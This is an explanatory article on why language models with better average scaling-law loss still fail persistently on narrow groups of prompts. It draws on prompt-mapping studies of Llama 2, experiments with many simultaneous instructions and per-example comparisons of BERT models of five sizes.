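# Model Size and Persistent Local Failures in Language Models

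## Scaling laws, averages and low-scoring regions

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Larger models perform better on average, and the improvement is so regular that researchers describe it with short formulas called scaling laws. These formulas describe averages over millions or billions of words. But users give a model one prompt (a text to answer) at a time, and a model can keep failing on some narrow kind of prompt as it grows, even while its average performance improves.

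### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count, N, is the usual measure of model size. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, because for every token, each parameter requires about two operations to compute the model's prediction and about four more to compute how to adjust the parameter.

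Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Suppose it gave probability p to the token that in fact came next. The penalty for that token is −ln p, which is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one hundredth. The loss is the average of these penalties over a body of text. A scaling law for model size then has the form

L(N) = L_inf + A·N^(−α)

L_inf is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the measured losses of a family of models. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss above L_inf by 2^(−α), so if α is small, the loss falls slowly as N grows.

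Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured this relation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, using models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embedding parameters. They trained the models on WebText2, which contains 20.3 million documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and averaged the loss over about 660 million tokens held out from the same collection. The average loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), so each doubling of model size reduced it by about 5%, and halving it would take a model about 9,000 times as large. The same models' loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages fell almost in parallel.

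That formula had no floor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added one and found that the new curve fitted models of images, video and mathematics problems, though they could not yet estimate the floor for language. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did estimate it. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and gave data a term of its own:

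L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss here is averaged over MassiveText, a mixture of 55% web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia. The team used the training loss, which estimates the loss on new text well as long as training does not repeat passages. Their exponent of 0.34 looks far steeper than 0.076 partly because it applies only to the loss that remains after subtracting the floor and the data term.

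The constants in scaling laws are less certain than the general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the results of Hoffmann and colleagues by reconstructing part of the data, questions their published confidence intervals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental regimes.

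### Giving prompts a place and a score

To locate a model's failures, researchers usually represent each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes. The network is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The embeddings place prompts as points in a prompt space, with related prompts close together. A clustering algorithm can then divide the points into groups.

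Closeness in such a space mostly reflects topic, so prompts of different difficulty can land near each other. For example, a request for a romantic adventure story about a robot lands near a request for a romantic story, although the first is harder because it has higher specificity, meaning that it puts more constraints, stated or implied, on a valid answer. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the points with boxes. A box's centre represents the topic and its size the range of valid answers, so the box of a specific prompt should lie inside the box of a more general one. The paper uses this method to map Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question requires, embeds the description in place of the question, and splits the results into ever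 smaller clusters.

A program can mark the response to a mathematics problem correct or incorrect, but a person or another language model has to rate an essay or a story. The aggregate score is the mean over a whole test, and it can hide large differences between types of problem. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 75.1% of the problems on combinations and arrangements in the MATH benchmark but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships.

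A low-scoring region is a group of related prompts on which a model's answers score poorly. When the region is small and the model handles the surrounding prompts well, it is a fine-grained failure region. Researchers must choose a cut-off for a poor score, and their choice affects what a comparison of two models can show. Bhuiya and colleagues count a cluster as a weakness if its average score is at or below the 25th percentile. A percentile depends on the scores it is calculated from, so if each model has its own cut-off, even an excellent model will tend to have weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues set a fixed accuracy threshold and use a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy on a group falls below it by more than chance would explain. With a fixed threshold, the number of weak groups can fall to zero, which makes it better for measuring progress as models get larger. Under either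 rule, a search through hundreds of groups will find some that scored badly by chance, and Zeng and colleagues note that their test does not formally correct for this.

The groups also don't have to match a benchmark's subject headings. *FailureScope* (2026) clusters tasks mainly by which models fail them, and 86.7% of the clusters contain tasks from at least two benchmarks. The clusters are poorly separated (0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1), so their exact borders are not very reliable. Still, a table of scores by subject could easily miss a weakness that spans several subjects.

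### Three claims that scaling laws get credit for

People who say that models improve with scale may mean that average performance improves, that performance improves on every prompt, or that the gaps between groups of prompts close. A scaling law describes only the average, because the single loss it predicts is a mean over a particular collection of text.

Early evidence suggests that the smooth trend in average loss also holds for individual images and passages of text. Henighan and colleagues tested whether the overall trend blends many different ones. They computed each model's loss on each of a thousand test images and in essentially all cases saw the same smooth curve as in the average. A quick look at randomly chosen passages of text gave the same impression. But the loss on a single image is itself an average over thousands of predictions, because a 32 by 32 pixel image is 3,072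 tokens long in their encoding. The loss on a passage of text is also an average.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens. The average loss followed a power law in model size, measured by computation per token, but the loss on most individual tokens stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short range, and levelled off again. Over the course of training, some tokens remained unlearned, and the fits had to allow for others whose loss rose. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed a theory in which smooth laws average over many such small jumps. So "every example improves" is a fair summary of long examples in a random sample, but a poor guide to a single prediction that may determine whether an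 answer is correct.

Whether a larger model narrows the gap between two groups of prompts can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a larger model cuts the error rate from 20% to 5% on one group and from 40% to 20% on another. The difference between the error rates shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the weaker group's error rate goes from twice the stronger group's to four times. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) uses ratios and finds that some gaps narrow with scale while others persist or widen.

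Predicting a model's answers from its loss is a further step. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar capabilities, whatever their size, so long as the composition of the training data stays fixed; the relation between loss and a given capability is not always predictable, or even monotonic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two models can have the same average loss but different distributions of loss across tokens. The two findings are consistent if data composition usually shapes the distribution, but in that case equal loss is weak evidence that two models from different developers have similar capabilities.

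### The arithmetic of a small pocket

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 prompts, a small model scores 70% overall and a large model scores 85%. In one region of 100 prompts, each model answers only ten correctly, though not necessarily the same ten.

| | Correct in the pocket (of 100) | Correct elsewhere (of 9,900) | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 6,990 | 70.0% |
| Large model | 10 | 8,490 | 85.0% |
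| Large model, pocket repaired | 100 | 8,490 | 85.9% |

The aggregate score rises by 15 points while the pocket's score stays the same. Raising the pocket from 10 correct answers to all 100 would add only 0.9 points. In general, a group that makes up a share w of the test adds w times its own improvement to the aggregate, and here w is 0.01. The pocket's share of the remaining errors doubles, from 90 of 3,000 to 90 of 1,500, because there are fewer errors elsewhere.

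Sampling error makes the pocket even harder to detect from the overall score. If 10 of a test's 1,000 prompts came from the pocket, an overall score of 85% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is more than the repair would add to the score. The difficulty is in finding the pocket, since the failure is easy to measure once its location is known. With 100 prompts from the pocket, a score of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, so it is clearly distinguishable from 85%.

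Average loss hides small groups in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that their test loss varies by roughly 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions (seed noise). If a model acquires a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls by 5, a very large improvement, its average loss falls by only 0.005. This is a quarter of the seed noise, so the loss curve would look the same with or without the skill.

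### What else changes when a model is larger

Small and large models being compared seldom differ only in parameter count. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, so a developer who follows that advice also trains larger models on more data. The ratio of tokens to parameters varies widely among the models they list. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, about half a token per parameter, while their own Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or twenty per parameter.

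Chinchilla shows that more training data can outweigh a larger model. Its predecessor Gopher was four times as large and used about the same training compute, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The declines were between two and five points and may be partly noise, since each model was trained only once. Although the comparison is unusually close, it does not isolate the effects of size and data, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokeniser and a somewhat different mixture of text.

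Most publicly used models have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further on sample answers and ratings of answers so that it follows instructions. Developers often change this process between releases. A larger, newer model may refuse more often, write longer answers or follow a required format more reliably, and any of these can change its score on a group of prompts even if what it learned in its initial training on text is the same.

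Some research families of models hold the training data fixed. The Pythia models, which Michaud and colleagues analyse from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same collection, and the 60 models of Wang and colleagues all trained on 10 billion tokens. This isolates the effect of size, but with D fixed, the data term becomes part of the minimum loss. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained on 10 billion tokens cannot get below a loss of about 2.34 however many parameters it has. A pocket that survives in such a family may therefore reflect text missing from the training data, which extra parameters could not supply. When a pocket disappears in an ordinary comparison between commercial models, the cause may be more data or better post-training rather than size. A pocket that remains has persisted despite all of these changes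 together.

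## Mapping the weak prompts of Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters

Meta trained every size of Llama 2, released in 2023, on the same 2 trillion tokens, so comparing two sizes comes close to isolating the effect of parameter count. Bhuiya and colleagues drew separate prompt maps for the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models and coloured each map by how well the model answered. The larger model's map has less low-scoring area, but both models score badly on a region of mostly multilingual prompts. The larger model also still fails on small, scattered groups of very specific prompts in areas it otherwise handles well.

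### Boxes in place of points

A map of this kind has to record that one prompt is a stricter version of another. Bhuiya and colleagues define this relation with sets. C(a) is the set of constraints that every valid response to prompt a meets, and S(a) is the set of valid responses. More constraints leave fewer valid responses:

C(a) ⊇ C(b) if and only if S(a) ⊆ S(b)

When this holds, a entails b. For example, "Write a short adventure story about a robot" entails "Write a short adventure story", because any story that satisfies the first prompt also satisfies the second. The second does not entail the first. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this asymmetry.

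Boxes can. In PROMPT2BOX, a neural network called the encoder gives each prompt a centre c and a half-width δ in every dimension, and the box runs from c − δ to c + δ. Its volume is the product of its side lengths. The score for "a entails b" is the share of a's box that lies inside b's:

p(b | a) = Vol(a ∩ b) / Vol(a)

Suppose that in two dimensions the robot story's box is 2 by 2 and lies inside the adventure story's 4 by 5 box. The overlap has an area of 4, so p(adventure | robot) is 4/4, or 1, and p(robot | adventure) is 4/20, or 0.2.

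The difference matters when an analyst looks for weaknesses. Suppose the model in the paper's example, which writes good romantic stories but poor adventure stories about robots, scores 9 on a romantic story, 4 on a robot adventure and 3 on a romantic robot adventure. Ordinary embeddings place the romantic robot adventure next to the romantic story. A cluster of those two prompts averages 6, and the analyst concludes that the model is mediocre at romance. The team says its own clustering merges the two boxes that fit into the smallest joint box. The romantic story has a large box, so the two small robot boxes merge before either joins it. Their cluster averages 3.5, and the analyst correctly identifies robot adventures as the weakness.

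### Training the encoder and drawing the map

The team started from MPNet, an existing text encoder, and added two small networks that output the centres and widths. Training raises the overlap or entailment score of texts that belong together and lowers it for texts that do not. Hard box edges are awkward for this kind of training, so the team replaced them with smooth approximations. The 203,138 training examples come from five sources:

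| Source | Examples | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity Instruct | 50,000 | A prompt's box should overlap the box of its response |
| MultiNLI | 50,000 | Which sentences entail which others |
| WildChat, with rewritten prompts | 50,000 | A prompt's box should lie inside those of its more general versions |
| SURI | 50,000 | Prompts with the same goal but different constraints do not entail each other |
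| Links between Infinity Instruct and WildChat | 3,138 | Topic and specificity should share one space |

The WildChat examples began as real user prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt step by step into more general versions, with 4 to 10 levels of generality per prompt.

The boxes capture specificity to some degree. In a retrieval test with 688 queries, the encoder found a more constrained version of a given prompt 73.8% of the time, versus 64.0% for a comparable encoder that outputs points. In a smaller test, four people judged which prompt in each of 50 pairs was more specific, or whether the two were equal. A hierarchy built from the boxes matched their combined judgements 66.2% of the time, and one built from points matched them 37.2% of the time. The judges agreed with each other only 45.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, so specificity is a rather loose notion.

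To put the boxes on a page, the team devised a method called Box-SNE, which draws each box as a square. For each prompt i, it first computes how strongly i relates to every other prompt j, as a share of all of i's relations:

share(i, j) = s(i, j) / Σ_k s(i, k)

Here s is either the volume of the overlap or the entailment score. Box-SNE computes the same shares for the squares, then moves and resizes the squares until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible. Overlap gets a weight of 0.8 and entailment 0.2. The shapes have to be squares because rectangles with unconstrained proportions collapsed into thin slivers.

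### What the two maps show

The colours show scores from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses of 17 language models to a collection of prompts. Blue marks high scores and red marks low ones. With the larger model, red areas shrink across much of the map, as scaling laws would suggest, but the mainly multilingual region at the top stays red. Small red boxes are also scattered through the larger model's blue areas, and Bhuiya and colleagues interpret these as failures on highly specific prompts. They write only that "some of these failure regions exist in the smaller model".

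This comparison takes up one figure and one paragraph of the paper. The team does not count the red boxes or how many of them persist. Meta trained each model only once, so seed noise could explain some of the differences.

The multilingual weakness is probably real, because the scores do not depend on the encoder. The region's borders are less reliable, because the encoder may group Hindi or Spanish prompts by language rather than by topic. The team kept only English text from WildChat and Infinity Instruct, so the encoder had little chance to learn what distinguishes one Hindi or Spanish prompt from another. An obvious possible cause of the weakness is that Llama 2's training text was mostly English, which adding parameters does not change.

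The evidence for the small red boxes is weaker. Each may reflect a single response with a single rating, and another attempt at the same prompt might have scored well. A prompt's position also predicts its score poorly. When the team predicted the 70-billion-parameter model's scores from the five nearest prompts, the typical error was 1.47 points, against 1.77 for a random baseline. With that much scatter, any map would show some isolated red boxes. The team also reports that the boxes crowd together, so a red box that looks surrounded by blue may have different neighbours in the full space.

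It is also unclear whether the two maps show the same prompts. UltraFeedback does not have a score for every model on every prompt, and the team had to filter the prompts separately for each model for its clustering. If the maps also contain different prompts, a red box in the same place on both would mean that the models failed on similar requests, not that they failed on the same one.

The judge may cause an error in the opposite direction. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with a program that checks each instruction by fixed rules. On prompts with five instructions, the program found that 57% of responses followed all of them, while GPT-4o passed 82%. With ten instructions, the figures were 21% and 66%. If GPT-4 was similarly lenient when it rated UltraFeedback, the maps show too few failures on specific prompts.

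The appendix of Bhuiya and colleagues contains some further evidence on size, although the team does not discuss it in those terms. For each model, they clustered 500 prompts and measured how much closer neighbouring prompts were in score than randomly paired ones. Three families appear in more than one size:

| Family | 7B | 13B | 65B or 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.5% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
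| WizardLM | 17.5% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| UltraLM | – | 20.3% | 9.6% |

In all three, neighbours resemble each other less in the larger models. This would be expected if increasing model size removes broad weak regions and leaves scattered failures. But neighbours would also look less alike if the real differences between a model's scores shrink as it improves while the judge's random errors stay the same size. The pattern does not hold for OpenAI's models, where the figure is 18.0% for GPT-4 and 7.2% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

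### Why specific prompts are hard

Suppose a prompt has k constraints and a model meets each one independently with probability p. It then meets all of them with probability p^k. With ten constraints, that is 60% if p is 0.95 and 90% if p is 0.99. The probability falls below 50% at 14 constraints if p is 0.95 and at 69 if p is 0.99. So cutting the error rate per constraint to a fifth allows about five times as many constraints before the model is more likely to fail than succeed. The model still usually fails on prompts with more constraints than that, but a test made up mostly of simple requests would hardly show it.

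Bhuiya and colleagues offer an indirect check. They plotted the UltraFeedback scores of 16 models against the logarithm of box volume, smoothed the points, and fitted an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

score = b + L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

In this formula, x is the log volume, b the lowest score, L the height of the rise, x₀ its midpoint and k its steepness (not the number of constraints). Scores are low for the smallest boxes, rise through a middle range and level off for the largest. The smoothed scores were, on average, 45% closer to the curve with box volume than with prompt length. In a second dataset, rated by a different automated scorer, they were 18% closer, and prompt length gave the closer fit for three of 16 models. Llama 2 70B had the second-worst fit to box volume of the 16 UltraFeedback models.

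The curves agree with the multiplication rule on the direction of the effect but do not test it closely. If every added constraint cuts the box to a fixed fraction of its volume, success should fall fastest among the most general prompts and then flatten out. The fitted curves instead have a plateau at the general end. A rating scale with a maximum could produce that plateau. So could constraints that interfere with one another, because the first few would then lower success only a little and later ones would lower it more. Also, a judge can give a story a decent rating when it meets nine of ten constraints, but under the rule that story is a failure.

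### Experiments with many instructions at once

Harada and colleagues tested the rule directly on 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep. They attached one to ten compatible instructions to each task, like using exactly two bullet points, writing at least 400 words, or avoiding certain words. A program checked each response against every instruction. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed all instructions and, in the last column, the average success rate per instruction when there were ten.

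| Model | 1 instruction | 3 | 5 | 10 | Each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 36 | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 59 | 37 | 4 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95 | 71 | 40 | 2 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 73 | 57 | 21 | 85 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 95 | 90 | 78 | 98 |

Qwen2.5 72B follows a single instruction almost exactly 95% of the time, as in the earlier example. Multiplication predicts that it will follow all ten instructions 60% of the time, but it did so only 2% of the time. The prediction fails because the success rate for each instruction drops to 75% when the model has ten to follow, and 0.75 to the tenth power is about 6%, much closer to the result. In a test of six models, multiplying the rates for instructions given alone missed the true rate for ten instructions by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the rates measured with all ten present missed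 by 2. Failures within a prompt are therefore close to independent, but each added instruction makes the others harder to follow.

The two Gemma models give the cleanest comparison of sizes. The larger one does better throughout, and its lead grows from 11 points with one instruction to 29 with five, then shrinks to 4 with ten. The smaller model falls below 50% at three instructions and the larger at four. The larger model still fails, but its failures begin at more specific prompts, as the multiplication rule would suggest.

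Size is a poor guide to performance across developers. Qwen2.5 72B has eight times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B but does slightly worse when given ten instructions. Additional reasoning can help without more parameters. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, followed all ten instructions 53% of the time at its low effort setting and 78% at its high effort setting.

A second test, on Python code with up to six style rules, shows how one difficult rule can largely determine whether a model satisfies them all. With five rules, Gemma 2 2B satisfied all of them 21% of the time and Gemma 2 9B never did. Harada and colleagues trace many of the open models' failures to a rule that requires indentation of exactly two spaces, where Python programmers normally use four. If the success rate on one rule is close to zero, the product of the rates for all the rules is too, and a larger model's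 gains on the other rules hardly affect it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time when it had five others to follow.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a similar experiment on 15 newer models with up to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types. The average success rate per constraint was 72% with one constraint and fell by about 8% of its value with each addition, which gives 41% at eight. The models satisfied all eight together 5.7% of the time. Failures were again nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. If each of the eight constraints succeeded independently 41% of the time, all eight would succeed together less than 0.1% of the time. The observed rate is much higher, probably because the averages mix very different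 models and a few strong ones account for most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5's success rate fell below half only at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models were below half by three.

Her results include two models of the same generation but different sizes. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied every constraint in 12.4% of tests, and Llama 3.1 70B in 11.6%. Their rates on individual constraints were 46.4% and 44.6%. The larger model has nearly six times as many parameters, but its rate of complete success was less than a percentage point higher. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 64.2% of tests, but OpenAI does not publish its parameter count, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its lead comes from size.

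Vasileva also let models retry, but taking the best of five attempts raised the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two. This suggests that failures on heavily constrained prompts tend to recur and aren't just bad luck on a single response, though it can't show that for any particular red box in the Llama maps.

The type of constraint matters as much as the number. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. The best model included 68% of the 500. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (Arize, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in which current models included all 500 words and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000.

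The same GPT-5.5 fails more than half the time on seven of Vasileva's constraints. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a report with 99% of 5,000 required words would still fail an all-or-nothing test because it lacks about 50. The rest probably arises because a model can insert required words one at a time, but an exact number of sentences depends on the whole text. Vasileva found that with each added constraint, the success rate on structural constraints fell by twice as large a share of its initial value as the rate on word constraints did. The number of constraints is therefore only a rough measure of specificity, and the volume of a box presumably is too.

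All-or-nothing scores can also hide the benefit of a larger model. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules none of them produced a single perfect response. But a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would produce a perfect response to 80 rules only about once in 60 attempts, so a fairly reliable model and a bad one could both score zero. The two Qwen models he tested, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, are also too close in size for the comparison to show much.

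*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how many rules a model can follow at a fixed success rate. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the number of rules is a fair measure of load. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. Kutomanov tested only that model, but testing several sizes of one family would show how much the limit changes with size. He also cites a result by Wang and Sun that points to a real effect of size. They had models track the latest values of several items through a stream of updates, and found that parameter count predicted accuracy across models, while context window size did not.

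### Model size in EvalTree and FailureScope

Newer tools for finding weaknesses could provide the count that the Llama maps lack. EvalTree, developed by Zeng and colleagues, builds its hierarchy of skills from the test questions alone and adds a model's results afterwards. An analyst can therefore use one tree for two models of different sizes and list the branches where both fall below the same threshold. The method also guards against the mistake in the robot example by reporting a broad skill as weak only if every sufficiently large group beneath it is weak too. For example, it would not report algebra as a whole as weak because of poor results in abstract algebra alone.

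Zeng and colleagues used the weaknesses they found to choose new training examples. On the MATH benchmark, these examples improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as examples chosen for mathematical ability in general. So more training on the right examples can improve at least some low-scoring regions without adding parameters.

*FailureScope* reports failure rates for both of the Llama 2 sizes and for Llama 3 70B Instruct, a later model with about as many parameters as the larger of the two:

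| Group of tasks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic reasoning | 96% | 77% | 23% |
| Scientific reasoning | 88% | 78% | 73% |
| Word problems about ages | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| All tasks in the taxonomy | 90% | 74% | 44% |

These rates should be read cautiously because the taxonomy leaves out easy tasks, including only those that at least one of four leading models failed. The selection also seems faulty. All four models supposedly failed about 71% of the original MMLU questions and 91% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, which looks more like a scoring error than a lack of ability. In the science group, each of the four has a failure rate of only 2%, although the group should contain only tasks that at least one of them failed. The group of age problems may contain as few as ten tasks.

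The comparison between the Llama models is somewhat safer because their results come from a separate public leaderboard, and nobody selected the tasks based on these models' performance. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters reduced arithmetic failures by 19 points, and moving to Llama 3 at the same size reduced them by another 54. Llama 3 had newer training data, and the version tested had also been post-trained, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two. In science, the increase in size and the move to Llama 3 reduced failures by only 10 and 5 points.

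## Testing BERT models of five sizes on the same examples

The red boxes on the Llama 2 maps could be bad luck, since Meta trained each model only once. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reduced this kind of uncertainty in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* by producing fifty models of each size. They also looked for examples on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a stronger effect than persistent failure. On one task, the largest models did worse than the smallest on at least about 4% of examples, although their average accuracy was almost 10 points higher.

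### Fifty models of each size

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a language model for classifying text rather than writing it. It first learns to fill in missing words, which is called pretraining, and is then fine-tuned, or adjusted, on labelled examples of a particular task. Zhong and colleagues used five sizes: Mini, Small, Medium, Base and Large. BERT-Mini has 4 layers and roughly 11 million parameters, and BERT-Large has 24 layers and about 340 million.

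The team pretrained each size ten times on the same text, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks. In MNLI, a model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In QQP, it labels two questions from the website Quora as having the same meaning or not, and in SST-2, it labels a passage from a film review as positive or negative.

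Pretraining took about 3,840 hours on eight-core TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. To reduce computation, the team pretrained on passages of 128 tokens instead of Google's 512, and doubled the number of training steps. Their Base and Large models scored two to three points below Google's originals on MNLI, while the smaller models scored within a point of theirs. Some of the declines they found might therefore disappear with full-length pretraining.

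### What a single comparison gets wrong

Comparing one model of each size does not separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed used in fine-tuning. On MNLI, a single BERT-Large was worse than a single BERT-Base on 4.5% of examples and better on 7%. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of examples. Each was right on about as many of these as the other, so their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. The share of examples that one BERT-Base gets right and another gets wrong would thus be nearly as large as the 4.5% that BERT-Base got right and BERT-Large got wrong.

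Zhong and colleagues therefore define an example's instance accuracy as how often models of a given size get it right, averaged over pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Between two sizes, an example is decaying if its instance accuracy is lower at the larger size. The decaying fraction is the share of test examples that are decaying.

Even ten runs per size give only a rough estimate of instance accuracy. If models of both sizes get an example right half the time, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 22 points. A large test set will therefore contain many apparent declines caused by chance.

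### The mixed-group control

To estimate how many, the team split the twenty pretrained models into two mixed groups, each with five small models and five large ones. The groups have the same expected accuracy on every example, so any difference between them is noise. For any threshold, the team counted how many examples fell by at least that much in the real comparison and how many did so between the mixed groups. They proved that

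Decay ≥ E[observed − control]

where Decay is the true decaying fraction and E denotes the average over random seeds.

The proof considers the two kinds of example separately. If the larger models are at least as good on an example, the real comparison is between ten better models and ten worse ones, so a large apparent decline is unlikely. In the mixed groups the advantage cancels out, so a decline of the same size is at least as likely there. On average, such an example therefore does not increase the difference between the observed and control counts. A decaying example can increase it by at most one, so the expected difference cannot exceed the number of decaying examples.

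The results for BERT-Mini and BERT-Large on MNLI were:

| Measured decline in accuracy | Observed | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points or more | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| 90 points or more | 0.91% | below 0.0001% | 0.91% |
| 100 points | 0.48% | below 0.0001% | 0.48% |

The bound holds at every threshold, so the team took the highest difference, 3.87%. Choosing the threshold after seeing the data inflates the result by about a tenth for this pair of sizes, which would leave about 3.5%. The last row shows that on about one example in 200, all ten small models were right and all ten large ones were wrong.

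Each of the ten "models" in this calculation combines the five fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. The proof requires independent runs, and versions that share a pretraining run are not independent. Treating all fifty as independent gives a looser estimate of 6%, but the team reports the full set of tasks only in this form:

| Task | BERT-Mini accuracy | BERT-Large accuracy | Examples that improve, at least | Examples that decay, at least |
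|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% | 83.8% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| QQP | 87.3% | 91.0% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 94.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

On all three tasks, the larger models do worse on roughly one example for every three or four they do better on, if the two lower bounds are about equally tight. Examples that both sizes always get wrong appear in neither column, because their accuracy does not change. The decaying fraction therefore does not measure how many failures persist.

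The method also needs fewer models than the standard one, which tests each example separately and then corrects for the number of tests. With two models of each size, no single example can reach a p-value below 17%. By pooling examples, Zhong and colleagues got a lower bound above zero for every pair of sizes with only two pretrained models of each size. Even with ten of each, the standard method found no decay between Base and Large, while theirs found at least 1.2%.

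### Wrong labels and the search for a pattern

A better model can appear to do worse on an example if the example's label is wrong, a problem that has led other researchers to rebuild whole benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues checked for wrong labels among the decaying examples, those on which accuracy fell by at least 90 points. For each task, the first author judged 100 examples, some decaying and some drawn from the rest of the data as controls, without knowing which were which. On MNLI, 66% of the decaying examples had correct labels, 17% had debatable ones and 9% had wrong ones, compared with 86%, 5% and 5% of the controls. The second author repeated the exercise and reached the same overall conclusion.

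Faulty labels are thus more common among the decaying examples but do not explain all of them. If 66% of the 0.91% have correct labels, then about 0.6% of MNLI examples are correctly labelled and show near-total reversals. The samples were small, so the percentages of correct labels could be off by about ten points. The check also left out the milder declines, which account for most of the 3.87%.

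The team then read through the correctly labelled examples and found no interpretable pattern, such as a shared topic or sentence type, that would make them a low-scoring region like those the Llama maps seem to show. But the team checked only by eye, and they suggest tagging examples by features such as negation or numerical reasoning, which might reveal a pattern that reading missed.

The researchers had more success testing whether changes continue from one size to the next. At first, improvement from Mini to Medium seemed unrelated to improvement from Medium to Large. One reason is that Large cannot improve on examples that Medium always gets right. The researchers therefore grouped the examples by Medium's accuracy and calculated the correlation within each group. On MNLI, the correlation was positive in all ten groups, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33. For the more closely spaced sizes Small,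 Medium and Base, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.40.

If Medium does equally well on two examples, Large tends to do better on the one Mini did worse on. Likewise, an example that has started to decay tends to keep decaying. But the effect is weak. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, so results from small models are of little use for predicting how a large model will do on any one example.

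### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An error that a model makes every time is a different problem from one that it makes now and then. Zhong and colleagues separate the two by splitting the error on each example into squared bias and variance. If a is the instance accuracy, then

1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. An example that models get right 10% of the time has an error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance. At 90% accuracy the variance is still 0.09, which is most of the error of 0.1.

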